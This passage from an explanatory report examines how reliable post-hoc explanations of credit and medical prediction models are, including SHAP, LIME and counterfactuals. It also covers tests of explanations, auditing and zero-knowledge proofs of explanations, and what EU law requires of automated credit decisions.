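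An explanation of one prediction can be a poor guide to how a trained model treats similar cases. Günther and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest of 20 trees on Californian survey data to predict who has a high income. In the case they plot, a person would get the favourable prediction by working the hours given in the counterfactual explanation, but would lose it by working more. They also trained a forest of 100 trees on heart disease records. Patients of almost the same age, with otherwise similar records, received SHAP values for age with opposite signs. In an additive model trained on the same records, each patient's SHAP value for age depended on age alone. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases show that the problem occurs in trained models but not how common it is.

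The term "uninformative" is also stronger than the definition supports. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 counts as uninformative about trees of any depth, because any few applicants could be the exceptions. Yet the precision tells a lender that 95 percent of the applicants who meet the rule get the same decision, which is useful for planning even if it doesn't establish the decision for any one applicant.

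An informative explanation isn't necessarily useful. One theorem in the 2026 paper concerns SHAP values that come with a guaranteed limit on how much they vary among similar people. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an applicant scores 0.30, her explanation would count as informative even if the guarantee allowed similar people's scores to differ from hers by 0.69, which would rule out only scores above 0.99. Günther and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation contains. They note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, the kind of smoothness that makes gradients informative, but this family of functions is still quite complex.

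A defender of explanation tools could reply that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, and that "$14,000 would have been enough" accounts for it under both models. Günther and colleagues answer that the tools themselves probe the model at other inputs, so a method should be judged by what it reveals about the model's behaviour at those inputs. How much the explanation helps the applicant depends on what she wants to do. If she could deposit exactly $10,000 tomorrow, the letter would contain all she needs, but to plan two years of saving, she would need to know how the model behaves at other inputs.

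### Attributions that do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) starts from the question a reader wants an attribution to answer, such as whether a higher balance would raise the score. Its theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and a baseline, such as the average score. It is linear, roughly, if the attributions for a model made by adding simpler parts are the sums of the attributions for those parts.

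Completeness sounds like a virtue, but it ties the attribution to an average over people who may be quite unlike the applicant. Suppose a score depends only on balance, and four balances are equally common:

| Balance | $2,000 | $4,000 (hers) | $6,000 | $20,000 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Score from model D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

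Because the balance is the only feature, a complete method must attribute to it the whole difference between her score and the average, which is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 for both models. If she raised her balance to $6,000, her score would rise to 0.40 under model C and fall to 0.20 under model D. Most readers would take −0.15 to mean that a higher balance would help, which is true only under model C.

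No cleverer way of reading the number helps. If a reader who sees −0.15 answers "a higher balance would help" with probability p, she is right about model C with probability p and about model D with probability 1 − p. The two always add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the attribution and guessed. The theorem generalises this:

chance of a correct "yes" + chance of a correct "no" ≤ 1

Each chance is for the worst-case model of its kind. The same construction works with more features, because in an additive model SHAP gives each feature the value of its own function minus that function's average.

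The argument requires a family of models that includes both C and D. Bilodeau and colleagues call such a family "moderately rich" and say that neural networks easily meet this condition. The argument also requires other people in the population, such as those with $2,000 in the example, whose scores can offset the change. If the vendor guaranteed that a higher balance never lowers the score, model D would be impossible. The reader would then know that saving more can't hurt, but she would have learned it from the guarantee, not the attribution.

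The theorems apply to advice on how to get a better result and to the search for spurious features, such as a label on an X-ray that has nothing to do with the disease. They show that complete and linear methods can fail at these tasks, but not that these methods fail on every model. The theorems don't automatically cover LIME, because its contributions needn't add up to the gap, but a LIME line fitted very close to one file has the same weakness as a gradient.

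### Asking the model the question itself

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model repeatedly. They report that this approach can outperform many more complex attribution methods. To find out whether a balance of $6,000 would help the applicant, the bank submits her file with that balance. One query answers the question by returning 0.40 or 0.20, whereas a full SHAP calculation takes many queries without answering it.

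Models A and B are just as easy to tell apart. The bank can change her age to 34, her income to $55,000 and her balance to $14,500, and see whether the file passes. It can also send 1,000 versions of her future file with random balances between $14,000 and $30,000. Model B would refuse nearly 99 percent of them. If all 1,000 passed, the bank could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of balances in that range would fail.

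By Günther and colleagues' definition, even those 1,000 answers would be uninformative about an arbitrary function, because a function can match all of them and behave in any way elsewhere. Random sampling avoids this problem by estimating only the share of files that pass, but it can still miss a narrow exception. If a model refused balances between $17,350 and $17,360, a thousand random balances in the range would miss that interval more than half the time.

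The bank also has to know what to ask the model. The applicant can't query it herself, and the bank writes its letter before it knows whether she plans to save, earn more or move house. The theorems show that an attribution may serve none of these purposes, though it seems to serve them all. The bank could instead use the letter to invite her to describe her plan, and then test that plan on the model.

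### The nearest counterfactual is hard to find

The nearest counterfactual is informative about any continuous model because no closer input would pass. As described earlier, though, a counterfactual found with the usual search tools isn't guaranteed to be the nearest.

Even a very rough approximation is hard to guarantee. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum of Wachter and colleagues' search objective. Here n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial, so if p(n) = n and n = 100, the factor is about 10³⁰. The result covers neural networks with one hidden layer, forests of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models.

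A perfectly reliable rule is also hard to find. Such a rule could use the smallest set of features that guarantees a neural network's output, whatever the other features are. Artelt and colleagues list finding that set in a class of problems that computer scientists believe are even harder.

These are worst-case results, mostly for yes-or-no or categorical inputs, and Artelt and colleagues point out that little is known about continuous inputs such as income. They also say that imperfect searches often give useful explanations. The nearest counterfactual is easy to compute for monotonic models, in which raising a given input always moves the result in the same direction, if it changes the result at all. A vendor that builds its model this way also rules out behaviour like model B's.

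### Explanation cards

The 2026 paper by Günther and colleagues proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state how far it holds. An explanation card gives the usual output, the region in which it stays valid and a plain account of what the reader can and can't conclude. Cards for the two banks would look like this:

| Entry on the card | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Balance that would have passed | $14,000 | $14,000 |
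| Range in which the advice stays valid | $14,000 and above | $14,000 to $14,200 |
| Other refused applicants who would pass by adding $10,000 | Those with $4,000 or more | Those with $4,000 to $4,200 |

The applicant can now see from the card that model B's advice is almost useless for a savings plan, although the card does not improve that advice.

The paper's loan example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The explanation card recommends that a refused applicant open a savings account and build up 100 Deutsche Marks. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or in the number of people she supports might. The same advice applies to similar applicants younger than 26.5. A second card, for an income prediction, recommends a master's degree and 32 hours of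 work a week. It also includes a condition few people would guess, that the advice is valid only if the person doesn't go on to a doctorate.

For a decision tree, the provider can read these regions directly from the model. Each applicant follows a path of conditions, such as "savings above 100 DM" and "no checking account", to an endpoint called a leaf. Everyone who meets the same conditions gets the same result, so the conditions on a path to approval define a safe region. To find who else could use the advice, the provider shifts that region back by the recommended change and keeps the part where applicants are currently refused. The stated region may be smaller than the true one, because a neighbouring leaf may also lead to approval.

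Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a safe region around it is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. If the model uses several features, a promise that a higher balance will also pass isn't enough, because it covers only people whose other details exactly match the applicant's. The promise could still be valuable to an applicant whose other details won't change.

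Cards for SHAP are harder to write and to read. In the paper's example, a doctor has a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a prediction of heart disease. For a 53-year-old, the value is zero, so the doctor might conclude that the model would rate the patient as higher-risk if he were older. But the other features' SHAP values can change with age too. If age's contribution rose by 0.22 and the contribution of chest pain during exercise fell by 0.30, the predicted risk would fall by 0.08. The researchers found a real case like this in a model of 100 shallow trees, where the SHAP plot sloped upwards with age but the patient's predicted risk went down.

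Their card takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, varies only the age of each, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as dotted lines around the SHAP plot. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction for similar patients. If they are far apart, the card shows a warning against doing so.

A hospital with query access and its own patient records could draw such lines itself. Testing 20 values of each of ten features for 50 neighbours would take 10,000 queries, in addition to those for the SHAP values. The lines would describe only those 50 patients and the values tested. Sampling can show that exceptions to the safe region on a loan card are rare, but not that there are none. Only someone who can examine the decision boundary can guarantee that, and for a closed model that is usually the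 vendor.

Even the vendor may struggle to produce such cards for a neural network. The loan cards rely on a single decision tree, which people can already read to some extent. A neural network has no leaves to look up, so the vendor would have to prove a limit on the network's behaviour or build the model with such a limit from the start. The vendor may also be reluctant to publish the cards, because each one reveals part of the decision boundary to competitors.

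It is still uncertain whether cards would help applicants and doctors. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found it easier to understand counterfactuals that cover a region, but leave user tests of their own cards to future research.

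## How can anyone check that an explanation is right?

A lender that wants to write honest refusal letters still has to check whether its explanation tool works. It can rarely compare an explanation with the truth, because if it knew why the model gave a score, it wouldn't need the tool. Researchers instead look for signs of a good explanation, such as whether changing the features it names changes the score. Checking is harder for the applicant, because she has only one letter and the lender may prefer to give a reason she can't contest.

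### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks as important and measures how much the output changes. In the earlier loan example, the applicant scored 0.30, and the Shapley values attributed 0.175 of the gap to her debt and 0.125 to her income. Replacing her debt with the typical applicant's raises the score to 0.50, while replacing her income raises it only to 0.45. Debt has the larger effect, as the Shapley values indicated, so the explanation passes the test.

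If the tool had compared her with the approved applicant, who earns $70,000 and owes $5,000, income would have had the largest Shapley value. Giving her that applicant's income raises her score to 0.60, and giving her that applicant's debt raises it to 0.55, so this explanation passes too. The two explanations rank the features in opposite orders, but both pass because the test removes each feature the same way the tool did. A deletion test can catch a faulty calculation, but the lender can't use it to decide which comparison belongs in the letter.

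*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter test by Hooker and colleagues, "Remove and Retrain", which trains the model with and without the features an explanation ranks highest. The retrained model has learned to work without those features, so it doesn't have to process files with odd replacement values. But it may recover the missing information from a correlated feature, which can make a removed feature look unimportant even if the original model relied on it. A lender that buys scores can't run this test, because it can't retrain the vendor's model.

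### Stability tests

An explanation should stay the same when nothing important has changed. The lender can easily test this by running the tool twice on the same file. If LIME ranks debt first in one run and income first in the next, its random sample was too small to support either ranking.

Retraining the model is a harder test to interpret. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. A model can predict about equally well by relying on either, and chance during training may decide which one it uses. They prove that no ranking of such features can always reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature, all at once. If two features are interchangeable in the data, SHAP's ranking of them can flip in half of all retrainings. The three independent researchers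 found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values, which they report reduces flips to under 1 percent. Interchangeable features then rank as tied. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know what generally predicts default, but less useful to the applicant, because only one model refused her. If that model relied on her income and a retrained one relied on her debt ratio, an explanation that changed with the model would be right both times. A tool that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

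### Models with a known rule

Researchers can compare an explanation with the truth if they build the model to follow a rule they already know. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) trained networks to compute logical formulas with 100 percent accuracy, then ran explanation tools on them. Each network received twelve yes-or-no inputs, but its formula used only three to ten of them. Some formulas contained only "and" and "or". Others included "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, so changing one input to "yes" can make it true or false, depending on the other input.

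The table shows how often a tool's top-ranked inputs were exactly the relevant ones.

| Tool | And/or, 3 inputs | And/or, 10 inputs | With exclusive or, 3 inputs | With exclusive or, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX (the researchers' own) | 77.4% | 66.4% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| Shapley values | 70.4% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 15.0% |
| Saliency (needs the weights) | 45.8% | 38.2% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.0% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

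Kernel SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, so the gap between those two rows probably comes from the approximation. The researchers ran the existing tools at their default settings, and a lender that does the same should at least check whether its results change with more queries. The measure is also strict, since a tool that finds nine of ten relevant inputs counts as a failure.

Even when everyone knows the rule, people can disagree about the right explanation. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a past default or a high debt, and an applicant has both. The benchmark that Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues built on counts an input as relevant only if it is decisive. Neither of hers is, because changing one would leave the other. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both matter, and they give each input a degree of responsibility:

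responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change for this one to become decisive. For this applicant k is 1, so the default and the debt each get ½. B-ReX came closest to the responsibility values on randomly generated formulas, but the test is biased in its favour because its designers built it to approximate them.

A vendor's model has no published rule to check an explanation against, so the lender has to assume that if a tool works on twelve yes-or-no inputs, it also works on a loan file. Cue tests on language models have a similar limit, because researchers know only the one cause they planted.

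### When explanation methods disagree

Since each test has gaps, a lender might run several tools and trust whatever they agree on. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy contributed to the denial and another in which it counted against it.

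The researchers turned such complaints into measures. Two of them compare the k features that each explanation ranks highest:

feature agreement = number of features on both lists / k

rank agreement = number of features in the same position on both lists / k

Suppose one tool's top three features are loan applications, credit history and address, while another's are credit history, loan applications and address. Feature agreement is 3/3, but rank agreement is only 1/3, because only address is in the same position on both lists.

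Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on two tables of personal data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. For a network that sorted the articles by topic, rank agreement between methods over the top eleven words was mostly below 0.1. Even for a network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

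For photographs, how closely the methods agreed depended on what they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of the image, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, so one method's ranking was almost no help in predicting the other's.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the tools is wrong, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. It becomes a problem when a lender claims to give "the main reason" in a letter, because the lender then has to choose a tool.

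Agreement between explanation tools is also weak evidence that an explanation is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers control how much the tools disagree when they train a model. If tools agree about a model trained this way, the model may have become easier to explain, but the tools may also be making the same errors.

### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

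People are tempted to settle such disagreements by picking the explanation that makes most sense to them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used explanation tools in their work. In 68 percent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time. The researchers judged that in 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

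In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on a breast cancer dataset to 96 percent accuracy. They then trained a second classifier of the same type on random labels, so it had nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both classifiers correctly, but a doctor who found the explanation reasonable could not have concluded from it that the classifier had learned anything about cancer.

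Studies of people who use explanations have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. In the test of anchors described earlier, explanations helped people predict what a model would do. Krishna and colleagues cite less favourable findings. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists did not understand the standard tools well and couldn't use them effectively to find faults in models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Krishna and colleagues also cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani as evidence that explanations can make an unfair model look fair.

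An explanation can improve people's decisions overall while making them worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and loan officers follow its advice 70 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They decide correctly in 62 cases: 56 of the 80 where the model is right and 6 of the 20 where it is wrong. Now suppose that adding an explanation makes them follow the advice 80 percent of the time, still regardless of whether it is right. They then decide correctly in 64 + 4 = 68 cases. Their accuracy has risen by six points, but they catch only four of the model's mistakes instead of six. An explanation that contained no information could have the same effect if it sounded confident. A study therefore has to report people's accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong.

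### A provider with something to gain

So far the lender has wanted to know the truth. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting, in which the people who give and receive explanations share a goal, as when engineers look for a fault in their own model. But an applicant and the lender that refused her are in an adversarial setting. She might use the explanation to argue that the lender discriminated against her, so the lender has an incentive to give a reason she can't challenge.

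Researchers have built models that deliberately mislead explanation tools. A lender may not need such a model, because ordinary tools give it many explanations to choose from. On a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person they examined. All of them are true, so the lender can send whichever one is least likely to cause a complaint.

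The lender can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. When Bordt and colleagues used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical loan applicant, fewer than half also worked for another model that had made the same decision. The lender also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the background data.

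Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so an examiner has no correct explanation to compare with the lender's. Their argument is convincing for attributions, which depend on the chosen comparison. It is less convincing for statements that a query can test, such as "With a debt of $10,000 you would have passed," which is either true or false of the model.

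Anyone who can make that query can also make more useful ones, so Bordt and colleagues advise examiners with query access to ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates across groups on data the examiners choose. An applicant who has one letter and no access to the model can't follow that advice.

### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, examine what such a person can find out. They compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. Suppose he tells a guest that the club doesn't admit people in white shoes. The guest can check that he is wearing white shoes and that the bouncer has refused him, but not whether the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes.

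A lender may tell an applicant that it refused her because she had made five recent loan applications. Every possible yes-or-no rule that uses only features the lender is willing to name has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, so exactly half of these rules would refuse her. The lender can therefore always point to a rule that fits her refusal, and nothing in her own file can show that it actually used a different one. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that nobody can detect a false reason from a single explanation.

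If a bouncer turns a guest away and falsely blames his white shoes, a second guest can expose the lie by getting in with white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they are identical in every feature that the provider admits to using but receive different decisions. A single pair proves that the decision depends on something else, but failing to find one doesn't rule this out until someone has tested every possible combination of features.

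To see how rare these pairs are, they trained 30 small networks on the German loan data. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as the four features a lender would want to hide. For each of 50 people whose files were not used in training, they then replaced the values of these features with those of the other people. Swapping all four changed the prediction in 4.25 percent of cases, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27 percent.

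If every pair has the same chance p of exposing the hidden features, the chance that none of n pairs exposes them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get this below 1 percent, an investigator needs 107 pairs when p is 4.25 percent and 1,704 when p is 0.27 percent. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a chance of 0.1 percent.

Stronger discrimination is easier to expose. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of files with one value of a hidden feature, but only 40 percent of the same files with the other value. The ratio of these rates is 0.8, the threshold in a rule of thumb for discrimination that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated. At least 10 percent of the pairs must then be incoherent, so checking 44 pairs is very likely to reveal one.

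These numbers are manageable for an investigator who can submit invented files, though a provider can limit or block such queries. An applicant would have to find real people whose other details exactly match her own.

The method also assumes that the provider's reason is a complete rule, meaning that everyone it fits gets the same decision. Many letters don't give such a rule. If the applicant finds a borrower who was approved with five recent loan applications, the lender can reply that this borrower had a longer credit history. An attribution of −48 points for loan applications doesn't imply that everyone with five applications is rejected, so an approval can't contradict it.

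### How many explanations an auditor must compare

Applicants could pool their letters, perhaps through a consumer organisation, and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters this would take. In its set-up, an auditor sees the files, decisions and explanations of a random sample of people but can't submit files of its own.

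Each explanation consists of a region around the person's file and a simple rule for what the model decides there. Anchors have this form, and the linear formulas of LIME can be read in a similar way. SHAP doesn't fit, because it isn't clear what region its values describe. The error of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the simple rule gives the wrong decision:

error = P(rule's decision ≠ model's decision, given that the person is in the region)

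The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have an error above some limit, such as 10 percent. To judge one explanation, the auditor needs to see other people in the same region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, a sample of n people will include about nλ from that region, so getting 20 people in every region requires a sample of roughly 20/λ.

| Smallest region covers | People needed |
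|---|---|
| 1 person in 20 | 400 |
| 1 person in 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 person in 1.16 billion | 23 billion |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can't, in general, manage with fewer explanations by adding up weak evidence from many regions. For any auditing method, there are a model and an explainer that it will misjudge at least a third of the time, unless the number of explanations grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

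The paper also describes a method that succeeds with a sample of this order, but the constants can be large. Its guarantee requires roughly 10,000 people per region, instead of 20, to distinguish errors just above a 10 percent limit from errors just below it, to within a tenth of the limit.

The last row of the table comes from an artificial example with data on three nested spheres. For a person on the outermost sphere, any linear explanation either has an error of at least one in six or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is one person in 1.16 billion.

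Explanations of loan decisions can be easier to check. The anchor method looks for rules that cover many people, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check its explanations when the data is a table with few features. They expect checking to be much harder for images, because an explanation of one photograph applies to almost no other real photograph.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem doesn't cover an auditor who can submit its own files. Such an auditor could fill one applicant's region with test cases without waiting for real applicants to appear there. But it would still learn only whether the explanations match the model's decisions nearby. The researchers call this match necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation that passes could still mislead people in some other way.

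### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

A regulator could require the lender to prove that it ran the explanation tool properly, instead of asking applicants to catch a false explanation. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system that combines two cryptographic tools to prove this for LIME while keeping the model secret.

To make a commitment, the lender calculates a short string from the model's weights and publishes it. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the lender can't produce different weights that match it. If every applicant's proof refers to the same string, the lender can't use one model for its decisions and another for its explanations, or change models after an audit without publishing a new string.

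A commitment doesn't show that the lender used the model in the envelope. For that, the lender attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the statement is that the committed model gives the applicant's file this decision, and that LIME, run on the same model, gives this explanation. The system works as follows:

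1. The lender commits to a random number in advance, and the applicant sends another. Together they determine which altered copies of her file LIME uses, so the lender can't keep drawing new samples until it likes the result.
2. The lender runs the model on the copies and fits LIME's linear formula to the outputs.
3. The lender creates a proof that the committed model gave those outputs and that the formula fits them almost as well as any formula could.
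4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

Step 3 saves work because checking a solution is easier than finding one. The lender supplies a lower bound on the best possible fitting error, and the proof shows that the error of the lender's formula is within a small tolerance of that bound.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small networks with two layers of 16 hidden units, trained on three datasets about income and credit. LIME used 300 altered copies of each person's file. If all the copies get the same decision, LIME has nothing to explain, so they also tried BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby file with the opposite decision and explains the model there. The table gives averages from runs on a server with 64 processors.

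| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, with a proof of 13 KB, so checking is trivial for the applicant. At that rate, a lender with 300 refusals a day would need about 7.5 hours of server time, which is affordable. But the proof has to cover a run of the model for every altered copy, so a vendor's much larger network would take longer to prove, and how much longer was not tested. Rounding the weights to a form that the proof software accepts also reduced the networks' accuracy by about 1 percent.

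A valid proof shows that the lender followed the explanation method, but not that the method produces a good reason. LIME can be unstable or, in Günther and colleagues' sense, uninformative even when the lender runs it correctly. The lender may also have chosen settings, such as the width of the neighbourhood, that made its model look good. Committing to the settings stops the lender from changing them for each applicant, but only an outside rule would stop it from choosing convenient ones at the start.

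Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap. A lender could train the model itself to make biased decisions with harmless-looking explanations, and every proof would still be valid. Ruling this out would require a further proof of how the lender trained the model, and other researchers are working on such proofs.

The proof also covers only the model's calculation, so it can't reveal a mistyped entry in the applicant's file or a change in the lender's threshold.

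## Does an outside explanation meet the legal duty to explain?

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, so the lender's letter has to satisfy the law as well as the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union described in detail what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

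A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her creditworthiness as too low. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". That phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

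D&B had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". It went to court, claiming that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough information for her to understand the score, and that D&B had not properly justified withholding the rest. The decision became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying that D&B had already done enough, and she challenged the refusal in court.

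The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B had to disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want such a check because the information CK received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

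### What the company must explain

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires, and the CJEU answered that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her give her view of the decision and contest it.

A company has to describe the process well enough for the person to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds that she should also understand how the company used them. The formula alone would not meet this standard, and neither would a detailed description of every step, since most people could not follow either. By the same reasoning, a vendor could not meet its duty by publishing the billions of weights in a neural network.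 A company also cannot refuse to explain a model because it is complex.

The judges suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as "With two fewer loan applications, you would have scored 604 and passed." But the judges left the decision to the national court and did not say how many changes the company must describe.

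D&B also has to explain why the assessment it gave the phone company differed from the result it gave CK. Her right to check that her data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15 than her right to an explanation, so a company can't satisfy one by respecting the other.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance, because the person's rights must be weighed against the company's in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The company's interest can limit what the person learns, but it should not leave them with no information.

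US courts have been more accepting of secrecy. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS. The court accepted the lack of an explanation for the score because the score was proprietary and there were separate reasons for the decision.

The European procedure makes it easier to catch a vendor that gives a false reason, which a person can't detect from a single letter. A judge who has the formula and CK's data can recalculate CK's score. With a neural network, the judge could confirm the score the same way but would still need an explanation tool to find out what produced it.

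### When a bought-in score counts as the decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This could leave a gap when one company calculates a score and another uses it. For example, a credit bureau could say it only supplied a number, and the lender could say it made the decision itself.

The CJEU closed much of this gap in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). Górski explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The lender that refuses everyone below 600 clearly does, so the vendor can owe the applicant an explanation. This helps her because the vendor can inspect its own model. But the vendor may not know the lender's threshold, in which case its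 explanation of the 583 would leave out part of the reason for the refusal. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence.

Under Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer can ask for an explanation whenever her credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer also has a right to express her point of view. Article 18(3) limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, so an explanation showing that the lender used other information could give her grounds for a complaint. As adopted, the directive requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026.

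Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. But the article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. It could still matter for other decisions, such as hiring.

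| Law | When it applies | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is fully automated and has a significant effect | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be the score's vendor | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing | The lender | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing |
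| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with a significant effect relies on a listed high-risk system, and no other EU law gives the right | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Would an attribution or a counterfactual be enough?

The words "actually applied" exclude some of the explanations companies sell. If a language model sees only the applicant's file and the refusal, its rationale is a guess about the procedure. An explanation based on a surrogate describes an imitation of the vendor's model. The judgment sets no minimum for how closely a surrogate must match the real model, but a lender would struggle to defend one that approves an applicant the real model refused.

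A feature attribution comes closer to meeting the duty, because it lists the data that affected the score. European courts have disagreed about whether an explanation has to cover the individual case. Górski describes a 2023 ruling by Amsterdam's court of appeal that a company must disclose only the overall weights it uses for everyone. An adviser to the CJEU in the SCHUFA case wanted both the overall weights and the reasons for the particular result. The CJEU has since said people have a right to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism, so overall weights alone now look insufficient.

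An attribution can still mislead the applicant if the letter doesn't state the comparison it is based on. With the observational version of SHAP, it can also include data that the model ignores, and this would misinform her about which of her data the vendor used.

A counterfactual is easier to understand, and the lender can test it with one query, but it mentions only the data it changes. The letter that best fits the judgment would probably list the data used, state the threshold of 600, give the largest contributions with their comparison, and add one or two tested counterfactuals. An explanation card could also state how far the advice holds. But if the bureau calculates scores from its own records, the lender doesn't know what data went into the score and can't write such a letter without the bureau's help.

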